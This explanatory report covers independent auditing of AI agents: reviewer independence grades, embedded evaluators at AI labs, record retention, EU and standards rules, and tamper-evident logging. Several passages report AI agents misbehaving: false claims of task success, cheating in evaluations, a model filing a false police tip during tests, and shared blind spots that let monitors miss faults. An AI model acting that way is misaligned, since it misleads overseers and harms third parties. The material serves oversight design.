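Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Some auditors had probably never taken the readings, because a full audit of a typical plant cost around 40,000 rupees, far more than the usual fee.

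Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. Under the new system, the gap was about five points.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system. The difference between the systems therefore can't be explained by the new one attracting more honest auditors.

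The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. According to a later summary of the work by Duflo and colleagues, the state adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. A higher fee alone gives an auditor no reason to measure anything. If repeat readings were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, because the plant could hire someone else next year. There is some evidence that the reward for accuracy helped, since reported pollution at the new-system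 plants jumped just as the reward began.

Under the old system, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. Auditors filed false reports anyway, so rotation and the threat of decertification aren't enough when the plant chooses the auditor and hardly anyone checks the work.

Studies of credit ratings offer weaker evidence in the same direction. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In another study they cite, of a single agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-oriented ratings team. This supports having a separate internal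 unit, although neither study was an experiment.

### How far the result carries over

An airline that hires a firm to review its agent creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues believe this problem exists in all third-party audit markets, but they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

The size of the effect probably doesn't transfer to reviews of AI agents. Gujarat's auditors competed on price until the fee no longer covered the work, and everyone involved considered the reports unreliable. A well-known firm with many clients has more to lose from a false report, although Duflo and colleagues note that reputation hasn't reliably kept reporting honest in the United States, even in markets with few competitors. Gujarat also had a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas a more honest reviewer of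 a refund agent won't change much if nobody acts on a bad report.

An agent's work is easier to recheck than a plant's pollution in one respect, because a saved trace is the same for every reviewer. The colleges typically arrived ten days after the auditor, when the pollution might have changed. But pollution can be checked against a numerical limit, while some criteria for agents require judgment. If two reviewers disagree about whether the agent explained the fee clearly, a recheck can't prove that either was dishonest. The lesson from Gujarat therefore applies most directly to criteria such as the approval rule, where someone can show that a reviewer got it wrong.

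The experiment assigned auditors for a year at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings, because it takes time to learn a client's books. Reviewers of an agent with dozens of tools and a long policy also need longer assignments, for the same reason.

### Grading independence on three axes

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed grading a reviewer's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate questions: who controls the reviewer, what technology the reviewer shares with the agent, and who could have altered the evidence without anyone noticing. Evaluators usually describe a reviewer as either independent or not.

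| Grade | Control of the reviewer | Shared technology | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the agent can't edit but the operator or provider can |
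| 2 | A separate organisation that the operator hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and set of tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | A party that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from a protected environment that also proves which code produced them |

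The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that someone who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. A reviewer who depends on the operator can keep quiet about a fault, a reviewer built on the agent's own model may miss it, and altered records can hide it from anyone.

If a supplier won't disclose which model its reviewing tool uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1. A person who repeats a check without AI counts as grade 3 on technology for that check. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person must sign the conclusion and have the authority to withhold it.

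Applied to the refund agent, the grades look like this.

| Review | Control | Technology | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a monthly report on its own compliance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal audit has a second agent, on the same model and tools, read the harness's logs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An outside firm does the same | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal audit runs its own code directly on the payment and approval logs | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
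| An outside firm runs that kind of code on signed logs with an outside witness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| An insurer appoints and pays that firm | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The third row is surprising because the airline has paid for an outside firm and still has a grade of 0. If the refund agent mistook a pending approval for a granted one, a reviewing agent built on the same model could easily make the same mistake. Code that compares the two times would avoid it, as would an internal auditor who looked up the times by hand, so the airline can fix this weakness without hiring anyone.

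The fourth row has a different weakness because its code relies on a record that someone could alter. If someone at the airline changed the approval time from 14:06 to 14:04, the code would report a compliant payment, and only better evidence would prevent this. Even a signed log can leave out some refunds, so Ghanem and Al-Bander ask for a separate statement of what each record covers, what it leaves out and why.

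### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit, like the one in the second row, would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The number is easy to misread as a test result. It is the product of two quantities:

chance of finding and reporting a fault = chance of catching it × chance of reporting it = 0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 0.059

The first number comes from a model of shared blind spots. Suppose the agent and the reviewing agent each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of those misses have a common cause that affects both. Both agents then miss the same 9% of all faults through the common cause, and another 0.01% through unrelated mistakes. The reviewing agent therefore catches the remaining 0.99 points of the agent's 10%, or 9.9% of the faults the agent missed. The second number is the assumed chance that an internal team reports what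 it finds.

Nobody measured the 10%, the 90% or the 0.6. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the 90% and the 0.6 within a range they considered plausible, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors would find themselves, so the figure isn't a detection rate for internal audit teams.

In the same model, using different technology from the agent's helps more than using an outside reviewer. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model would find and report 8.9% of faults in its worst category, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and the strongest evidence. This comparison assumes a 90% chance that an outside firm paid by the operator reports what it finds. In Gujarat, auditors hired by the plants reported violations only about a third as often as the colleges found them. That figure isn't directly comparable with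 the 90%, because some of those auditors had probably skipped the measurement rather than hidden the result, but 90% still looks optimistic for a reviewer whose work nobody checks.

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that taking the lowest grade also has problems. A 2 for control and a 2 for technology may not offer equal protection. In their model, the internal team just described, with an overall grade of 1, does better than a review that scores 2 on every axis. They recommend publishing all three grades and treating the lowest as a summary. No experiment has tested whether the grades predict how many faults a reviewer finds. An operator can still use them to find the weakest part of a planned review, which doesn't depend on the model's assumed numbers.

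Existing rules mostly address only who controls the reviewer. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander say it covers impartiality but not shared technology or the integrity of evidence. A certifier could therefore meet the standard and still rely on the agent's own model and on logs that the company could rewrite. Ghanem and Al-Bander find the same gap in New York City's 2021 law on audits of hiring software. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva write in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that the law's scope also appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

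### Outside evaluators at AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable models have been working out terms for outside reviewers. These reviewers mostly look for catastrophic risks, but they have to settle the same questions about access, payment and publication as reviewers who check how an agent handles refunds.

OpenAI has supported independent tests of early model versions since GPT-4, with outside teams using their own methods. In spring 2026, the nonprofit METR went further and reviewed Anthropic's argument, made in a report, that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was low enough to accept. METR (2026) published the review and then an updated version, and both include an appendix on the review process and the differences between the two versions.

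METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material behind its conclusions. METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers can't check this material, but they at least know which conclusions rest on it.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. An airline's outside reviewer could easily include the same statement in its report, and readers would learn something from its absence.

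Since then, some evaluators have moved inside the companies. Under terms Anthropic published in October 2026 (*An update on independent evaluators*), six METR staff have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

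More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have signed a letter on what arrangements for embedding evaluators should guarantee. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets five conditions.

- Evaluators keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
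- Each company brings in several evaluators with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company may redact only to protect a few interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Companies don't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators have funding that would survive such results.
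- Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These conditions allow the company under review to pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. Gujarat's auditors also had reason to be lenient because they wanted to be hired again, and a ban on paying for good findings wouldn't have removed that incentive. The condition on secure funding comes closer to removing it, but the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money.

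The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for third-party evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. It lists METR, Transluce and SecureBio among the early adopters.

### The case against calling them independent

In two blog posts, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that these evaluators are too close to the industry to oversee it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) describes a pattern in which wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the evaluators of BP's and Shell's pollution had the same ties to those companies.

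Bak-Coleman applies the test for independence in METR's own policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. The argument is about appearance and structure, and Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that anyone softened. Former employees of AI companies are also among the few people who know where to look. But an audit exists to convince people who weren't there, so losing their trust makes it less useful even if every finding is correct.

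People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then wrote a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), on what the standard misses. AEF-1's checklist covers whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor, which leaves out someone who resigned last month or has a job offer. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

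One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures as the source for the talks, so METR told readers more than the question required. Another evaluator could follow the checklist exactly without disclosing such talks.

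AEF-1 also says that the company under review must not control the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the work. Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and the public announcements don't show whether it does. US heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A panelist with ties to a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects.

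The hardest problem is that an evaluator who wants to be invited to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, even if unpaid. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, and disclosure wouldn't help much, because every evaluator who depends on invitations would have to disclose the same thing. Someone other than the company therefore has to decide who gets access to the next model.

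### Which safeguard addresses which threat

An operator can borrow safeguards one at a time, but each deals with a particular threat and leaves others open.

| Threat | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator picks a lenient reviewer | Someone outside the agent's chain of command appoints the reviewer | The reviewer may not get to see the records |
| A bad report costs the reviewer money | A fixed fee from a central budget, and a contract for several reviews | The reviewer may do as little work as possible |
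| The reviewer skips the work | A second reviewer repeats a random share of the checks, unannounced | Both reviewers may share a blind spot |
| The operator shows only its best runs | A contractual right to choose runs from the full payment log | Someone may have altered the log |
| The operator buries the findings | A right to publish, with narrow redactions and a deadline | Readers can't check the redacted evidence |
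| The reviewer grows close to the team or wants a job there | Rotation, disclosure of recent jobs and offers, and a waiting period before the reviewer can join the operator | A new reviewer needs time to learn the system |

Almost any operator can afford to repeat a share of the checks. Suppose one reviewer reads 200 of the airline's runs and a second reviewer repeats 40 of them, the same 20% as in Gujarat. If the first reviewer wrongly passed 20 runs, there is about a 99% chance that the second reviewer's 40 include at least one of them. If the first reviewer wrongly passed only four, the chance falls to about 59%. The recheck is therefore a good way to expose a careless or dishonest reviewer, but a poor way to catch occasional mistakes. The airline should choose the 40 runs after the first reviewer has finished.

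The head of the agent project must neither choose the outside firm nor control its payment. If internal audit chooses the firm but the project head pays it from the project's budget, the firm still has an incentive to please the project head.

### How much independence an agent needs

Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest minimum grades of 1 on every axis for low-risk agents and 2 on every axis for high-risk agents. For safety-critical agents, they suggest 3 on control and evidence and 2 on technology. They call these grades placeholders because nobody has measured how much protection each one gives. The right level also depends on how much harm the agent could do before a person could stop it.

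If an agent only drafts replies that a clerk reads before sending, its builders can do most of the reviewing. Someone from another team should recheck a random sample of the builders' verdicts, using code or reading the drafts themselves rather than relying on the agent's model.

The refund agent moves money by itself, so its builders shouldn't make the final judgment on it. A reasonable arrangement would be an internal unit with written authority to stop a release, code that checks every refund against logs the agent's team can't edit, and an outside firm that re-evaluates a sample of the verdicts each year. If the airline wants to show the result to customers or an insurer, the outside firm should choose the sample and be free to publish its findings.

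If an agent could injure someone or empty an account before anyone noticed, its operator shouldn't choose the reviewer. If no regulator appoints a reviewer, an insurer or a group of customers could appoint one whose fee is fixed in advance.

Independence also matters more for criteria that require judgement, such as whether the agent explained the fee clearly or which reading of an ambiguous clause applies, because a lenient reviewer could always defend the verdict. It matters less for the approval check, because anyone with trustworthy copies of the two logs can rerun it and could expose a reviewer who lied, no matter who paid for the review. An airline that can afford only a few hours of outside review should spend them on the questions of judgement.

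## What records to keep, and for how long

Even an independent reviewer can check only what the operator has kept. How much to keep depends on what an auditor may later want to do.

| Check | What the auditor needs | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-read a verdict | The policy, the criterion, the trace, the grade and the reviewers' notes | Whether the evidence supports the verdict |
| Re-grade a stored run | All of that, plus the end state and the grader's code or prompt | Whether the grader applied the criterion correctly, and what another criterion would have given |
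| Re-run the test | The tasks, starting state, tools, instructions, settings, harness and the same model | Whether the agent still gets similar results |

A test is easy to re-run if it doesn't depend on anyone else's computers. Zhao and colleagues published a package for repeating part of CatchBench, a benchmark that includes a check for agents with more permissions than they need. The package specifies the exact version of every piece of software, and its script reproduced the full output byte for byte.

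Most operators can't guarantee that a test can be repeated later, because their agent uses a model hosted by a supplier. Once the supplier withdraws the model, the stored outputs are the only evidence of what the agent did, but an auditor can still re-grade them years later. A hosted model used as a grader can also be withdrawn, so the operator should keep its replies too.

Even if the model is still available, a re-run won't reproduce every verdict, because agents vary from run to run. If the airline's agent passed 90% of 300 runs, the same agent could score from about 85% to 95% on a second set of 300 by chance. Auditors can therefore use a re-run to detect a badly inflated pass rate, but they need the stored record of the original run to settle a dispute about one refund.

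### The evaluation record

The last column below is for a test run in which the agent pays the 255 dollars at 14:05.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and criteria | What counted as compliance that day? | Refund policy, version 4; criteria, version 3; written interpretation that the agent may mention the fee at any point in the run |
| Task and starting state | What did the agent have to do, and what was in its systems? | Cancel a 300-dollar ticket with a 45-dollar fee; database copy 12; the simulated supervisor approves after two minutes |
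| Model and settings | Which system took the test? | Model name and dated version, as returned by the supplier; sampling settings; limit of 40 steps; harness version |
| Instructions and tool definitions | What did the agent know about its job and its tools? | Instructions, version 11; five tools; the payment tool's description doesn't mention approval |
| Trace | What did the agent do, and in what order? | Every message, call, argument and tool output from 14:02 to 14:07 |
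| End state | What had changed by the end? | Booking cancelled; one refund of 255 dollars; all other records unchanged |
| Graders | How could someone repeat the grading? | Code for the approval check; model, settings and prompt for the fee check |
| Raw grades | What did each grader return? | Approval: fail, paid at 14:05 and approved at 14:06. Fee: pass, with the model's full reply |
| Review | Who checked the verdict, and what did they find? | Two reviewers, working separately, blamed the agent and cited the payment and approval entries |
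| Overrides | Has anyone changed the verdict? | None |
| Final verdict | Which rule combined the grades? | Fail, because one critical fault fails the run |
| Place in the test | Is any run missing? | Run 118 of 300; seven runs crashed and five were undecidable, all kept with reasons |

Operators can easily forget to record the tool definitions. Here the agent broke the policy, but the engineers might begin by adding the approval rule to the payment tool's description. Zhao and colleagues want each run's record to list the versions of the model, the matching tool definitions and every control, such as an approval gate. Without those details, nobody can show that the agent in use is the one the operator tested.

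The arguments of each call matter just as much. AIMS, a draft internet standard on the identity of AI agents, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. Zhao and colleagues point out that these include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent paid a refund but not the amount, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the approval rule applied.

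The logs also need a shared identifier for each transaction, so an auditor can match a payment in the trace with the same payment in the finance system. Without it, two $255 refunds on the same afternoon would be hard to tell apart.

The operator should save the graders' full replies because the final verdict may leave out something they noticed, as happened with the coffee-ordering agent. If that company had saved only passes and fails, the researchers couldn't have found the suspected bugs recorded in the grader's notes.

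Crashed and excluded runs also belong in the record. If the airline numbers its planned runs from 1 to 300 before it starts, an auditor who finds records for only 288 can ask about the other 12.

### Auditable Agents

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al., April 2026) gives a way to judge whether a record is good enough. It divides an auditor's verdict on an action into five parts, each needing its own kind of evidence.

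| Dimension | The auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a payment but not its amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log leaves out an earlier payment attempt that the system refused |
| Policy checkability | Is there enough information to decide whether the action complied? | The approval has a date but no time |
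| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | Two agents share an account, and the log names only the account |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | The agent's own team can edit the log |

A record can score high on one dimension and low on another. Suppose an auditor has only the harness's log of the refund. Five actions matter to the policy: the approval request, the cancellation, the payment, the supervisor's approval and the message about the fee. The log contains all of them except the supervisor's approval, so its action coverage is 80%. If it holds every necessary field for the other four, its record fidelity is 100%. But the auditor can check only one of the airline's two rules, the fee rule.

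The paper defines a rule as decidable only if the record contains every required field, so its proof that one missing field makes a rule undecidable is short. Nian and colleagues say that this isn't a deep result. It matters a lot in practice, though, because a log usually has the same format for every run, so one omitted field can make a rule uncheckable in thousands of runs. The definition is slightly stricter than practice requires. If a rule requires approval before payment, an auditor with dates but no times could still tell that a refund paid on Monday and approved on Tuesday broke it.

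An operator can apply the result before the first run by listing the fields that each rule needs and checking that some log contains them, because most gaps can't be closed later. Nian and colleagues tested a way to recover which agent wrote what by hiding a statistical signal in each agent's wording. When they removed all the agents' names from a group's output, the method attributed only 21 to 24% of it correctly, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. This kind of method can't restore a payment amount that nobody recorded.

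Recording the details during the run adds little time. One paper describes Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and saves the arguments, output, time and decision. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. It also wrongly blocked 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, which an operator could avoid by recording calls without blocking any.

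To make gaps visible, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card with six questions. The airline's card might look like this.

| Question | The airline's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with arguments, output and time |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Requests, approvals, refusals and retries, but not conversations after a handover to staff |
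| Which policies can a program check? | The approval rule, and part of the fee rule |
| How far can an auditor trace responsibility? | To the agent's version, the tool and the approving supervisor |
| What protects the record from changes? | Nothing protects the harness's log; finance controls the payment log |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The payment and approval logs still cover refunds, but nothing replaces the agent's messages |

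The card lets a buyer or auditor see a record's weak points before relying on it, but Nian and colleagues give no thresholds for how good a record has to be. They used their own tools for all their evidence and haven't yet carried out a complete audit of one system. They also limit the framework to rules that a program can check, so it doesn't cover whether the agent explained a fee clearly.

### Two views on how much to keep

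One view is that operators should keep everything, because nobody knows what a later auditor will ask. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends full logs, and several findings in this field depended on them. Advani could count false claims of success because the τ²-bench leaderboard had published whole conversations. Its graders had used them only to decide whether the agent completed the task. CAISI used stored transcripts to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Either discovery would have been much harder with only the fields needed for the original score.

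One argument against keeping full traces is that they contain too much that the operator has no right or reason to keep. A customer may mention an illness or a death in the family while asking for a refund. A tool's output may include a password. A trace from a test may reveal the correct answer, and an agent that later finds it could pass without doing the work. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it.

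Zhao and colleagues apply this narrower view only to the independent log that a payment system or email gateway keeps, not to the agent's own log. For the approval rule, the independent log would need to include the booking, the amount, the two times, the decision and the approver's role.

The airline can resolve much of the disagreement by treating test runs and live runs differently. Its test customers are invented, so it can keep full test traces if it removes passwords and protects the answers. Live conversations involve real people, so the airline could keep a narrow record of every refund for years but delete most full traces much sooner.

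The airline could also keep the full traces of a random 5% of live refunds for longer, with personal details removed. That would be 45 of the 900 refunds each month. If a new question led the airline to look for a fault that affected 5% of conversations, it would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one example in a month's sample. For a fault that occurred only once in the month, the chance would be 5%, so the sample can't replace the narrow record.

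### Redaction and access

Careless redaction, or removal of sensitive details from a record, also removes evidence. For example, a program that deletes every number from the agent's messages would delete the 45-dollar fee, so an auditor could no longer check whether the agent disclosed it.

Replacing identifying details with consistent substitutes is safer. If the booking code becomes "booking A" in the trace, the payment log and the approval log, an auditor can still match the three entries without knowing the customer's name. The airline should leave amounts and times unchanged, and mark every redaction so nobody mistakes it for a missing field.

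A common technique is to replace a code with its hash, a string calculated from it. Hashing alone protects short codes poorly. A booking code of six letters or digits has about 2.2 billion possible values, and a computer could hash all of them within minutes to find the match. The airline should include a secret key in the calculation and store that key separately from the logs.

Before relying on redacted traces, the airline should run its graders on both the redacted and unredacted traces of some runs whose correct verdicts it knows. If a verdict changes, the redaction has removed something the grader needed. Nian and colleagues list redaction, encryption and selective recording as plausible ways to protect privacy, but they haven't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit.

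Redaction can't remove all sensitive information, so the airline should also limit who can see the records. Engineers repairing the agent may need the redacted traces, but only a few reviewers need the originals. The airline should log who opens an original record and why.

Outsiders can interpret a published result without the whole record. The Canadian government post *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED) recommends that evaluators share enough about how they ran a test for readers to interpret the result accurately. An airline could publish its criteria, settings and counts, and let an auditor inspect the traces under a confidentiality agreement.

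### How long to keep them

Records have to last until someone notices a problem, which may take months. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

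An evaluator that deleted its traces after 30 days would have had nothing left to examine. It also could not have searched its other runs from July for the same behaviour, a search that has to include runs that passed.

An operator can't choose a safe retention period just from how quickly it found past faults. If the airline deletes everything after 90 days, it can rarely confirm a fault that comes to light on day 100, so 90 days will look long enough in its figures. The airline should also consider how late customers can complain and how long an investigation takes.

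Different records need different periods. The ones below are examples for the airline, and tax, consumer or privacy law may require others.

| Record | How long to keep it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and access keys | Don't store them | No criterion depends on them |
| Full traces of live conversations | 12 months | Complaints may arrive late, and investigations take time |
| Redacted random sample of live traces | 3 years | New questions may come up |
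| Narrow record of every live refund | 7 years | The airline can still check the approval rule |
| Full records of test runs | 3 years after the airline stops relying on the result | Someone may dispute a decision based on the test |
| Policies, criteria and graders | As long as any record they apply to | An auditor can't re-grade a run without them |
| Records in an open dispute | Until the dispute ends | Routine deletion would destroy evidence |

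Under this plan, an auditor could check whether any refund from the past seven years followed the approval rule. After 12 months, the auditor could no longer check the fee rule for most refunds, because the airline would have deleted the agent's messages. If the airline wants to make claims about fee disclosure in older refunds, it also has to keep the messages that mention fees.

The airline should record what it deletes, when and under which rule. Zhao and colleagues describe an invented firm that lost an hour of approval records while moving them to new storage. They treat the verdict on the affected email as undecidable, but also report the lost log as a record-keeping failure. A deletion record lets an auditor tell such a loss from a scheduled deletion.

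### What the law and the standards require

The EU AI Act treats logs of a system in use differently from records of its tests. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs are meant to help identify risks, let the provider monitor the system after release and let the organisation using it oversee its operation (VDE, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Both providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the system (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period.

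Article 11 and Annex IV require a provider's technical documentation to include test logs and dated, signed test reports. Article 18 requires the provider to keep that documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A provider may therefore have to keep a test record about 20 times as long as the minimum for a log of live use.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in use by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the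 design doesn't change.

The airline's refund agent doesn't appear to fit any of the AI Act's high-risk categories, so the Act probably won't require these records. It probably would cover an agent that decides whether people qualify for loans. Even then, as Zhao and colleagues point out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so an operator could comply and still be unable to show that its agent followed a policy.

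ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, provides more detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it reached its final draft in spring 2026, and the German standards body DIN's project page now refers to it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026. A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to link this technical work to the AI Act. Once the European standard is final and officially recognised, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

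VDE's summary of the 2025 draft lists error codes, failed operations, retries, escalations, times and component identifiers among the things to log. An airline that recorded details only when software failed would have learned little about the 14:05 payment, because the software worked. The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) shows that the draft also covers users' requests, their results and human oversight. The draft reserves long-term retention for logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes. It allows outsiders access only if they have permission, can store the logs securely and can delete them when they're no longer needed.

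The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has three relevant drafts, none of them binding.

- AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents it as a way to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes its three stages: choosing the objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.
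- AI 200-2 offers a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) says that it also applies to agents. The comment period ended on 6 October 2026.
- AI 300-1 lists what public documentation of models and datasets should or could include. NIST plans to submit a later version to a standards organisation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

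The last draft leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place for an agent's approval gate. Zhao suggested to NIST that the documentation cover tool definitions and explain what determines whether an action the model requests takes effect. For the refund agent, that explanation would show that the payment system accepts refunds without checking for approval.

| Rule | What it covers | Does it bind anyone? |
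|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Logs of high-risk systems in use | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 11 and 18 and Annex IV | Providers' documentation of high-risk systems, including tests | Yes, from the same dates |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Event logs of AI systems | Not by itself |
| NIST AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 | Evaluations | No |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Public documentation of models and datasets | No |
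| AS 1215 | Working papers of US financial auditors | Yes, but not for AI evaluations |

AS 1215, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, contains the most useful test of whether a record is sufficient. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work must be able to understand from the record what the original auditors did, what evidence they obtained and what they concluded. The record must also show who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Audit firms generally must keep these records for seven years. After a cut-off date, firms may add documents but not remove any, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason.

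The airline can try this test on its own evaluation by picking ten runs at random and giving the records to someone who understands refund policies and agent traces but took no part in the evaluation. That person would try to reach each verdict without help. Whenever they get stuck, the airline should find out what was missing and add it to the record for future runs.

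## Whether the operator's own records can be believed

An outsider could reach every verdict from the airline's records without help, and the records could still be false. Someone at the airline could later change the time of the 14:05 payment. The harness could also have recorded the wrong time or left the payment out. A seal, such as a hash chain or a signature, shows whether a log has changed since the harness wrote it. People disagree about whether a seal is enough.

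### How a seal works

Even a small change to an entry gives it a different hash, the string that a program calculates from it. In a hash chain, the program calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash:

hash 4 = H(hash 3, entry 4)

Here H is the hash function and entry 4 is the payment at 14:05. If someone changes the time, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets different hashes for entry 4 and every later entry.

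But anyone who can edit the log can usually recalculate the stored hashes too. A digital signature makes this harder, because signing takes a secret key, while anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature exposes changes by a clerk or an intruder who doesn't have the key, but not changes by the airline, which can alter an entry and sign the log again.

The remedy is for the airline to send its latest hash to a timestamping service or another company at regular intervals. The airline then can't change any entry the hash covers without creating a mismatch with the outside copy. It can still change entries made since it last sent a hash, so an airline that sends one every midnight has almost ten hours to alter the 14:05 payment.

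There is a good case for relying on hashed checkpoints held by an outside party and going no further. People usually have a reason to alter a log only after a dispute begins, when the outside party already has the checkpoint. Hashing takes very little computation, and the outside party never sees customer data. AIMS, the draft internet standard on agent identity, also requires audit records to be tamper-evident.

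### Records that were false from the start

Seals protect whatever the harness wrote, true or not, which is a reason not to rely on them. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a harness for coding agents. They added a hash chain to its record and made it falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The chain correctly verified all 28 records, because nobody had changed them afterwards.

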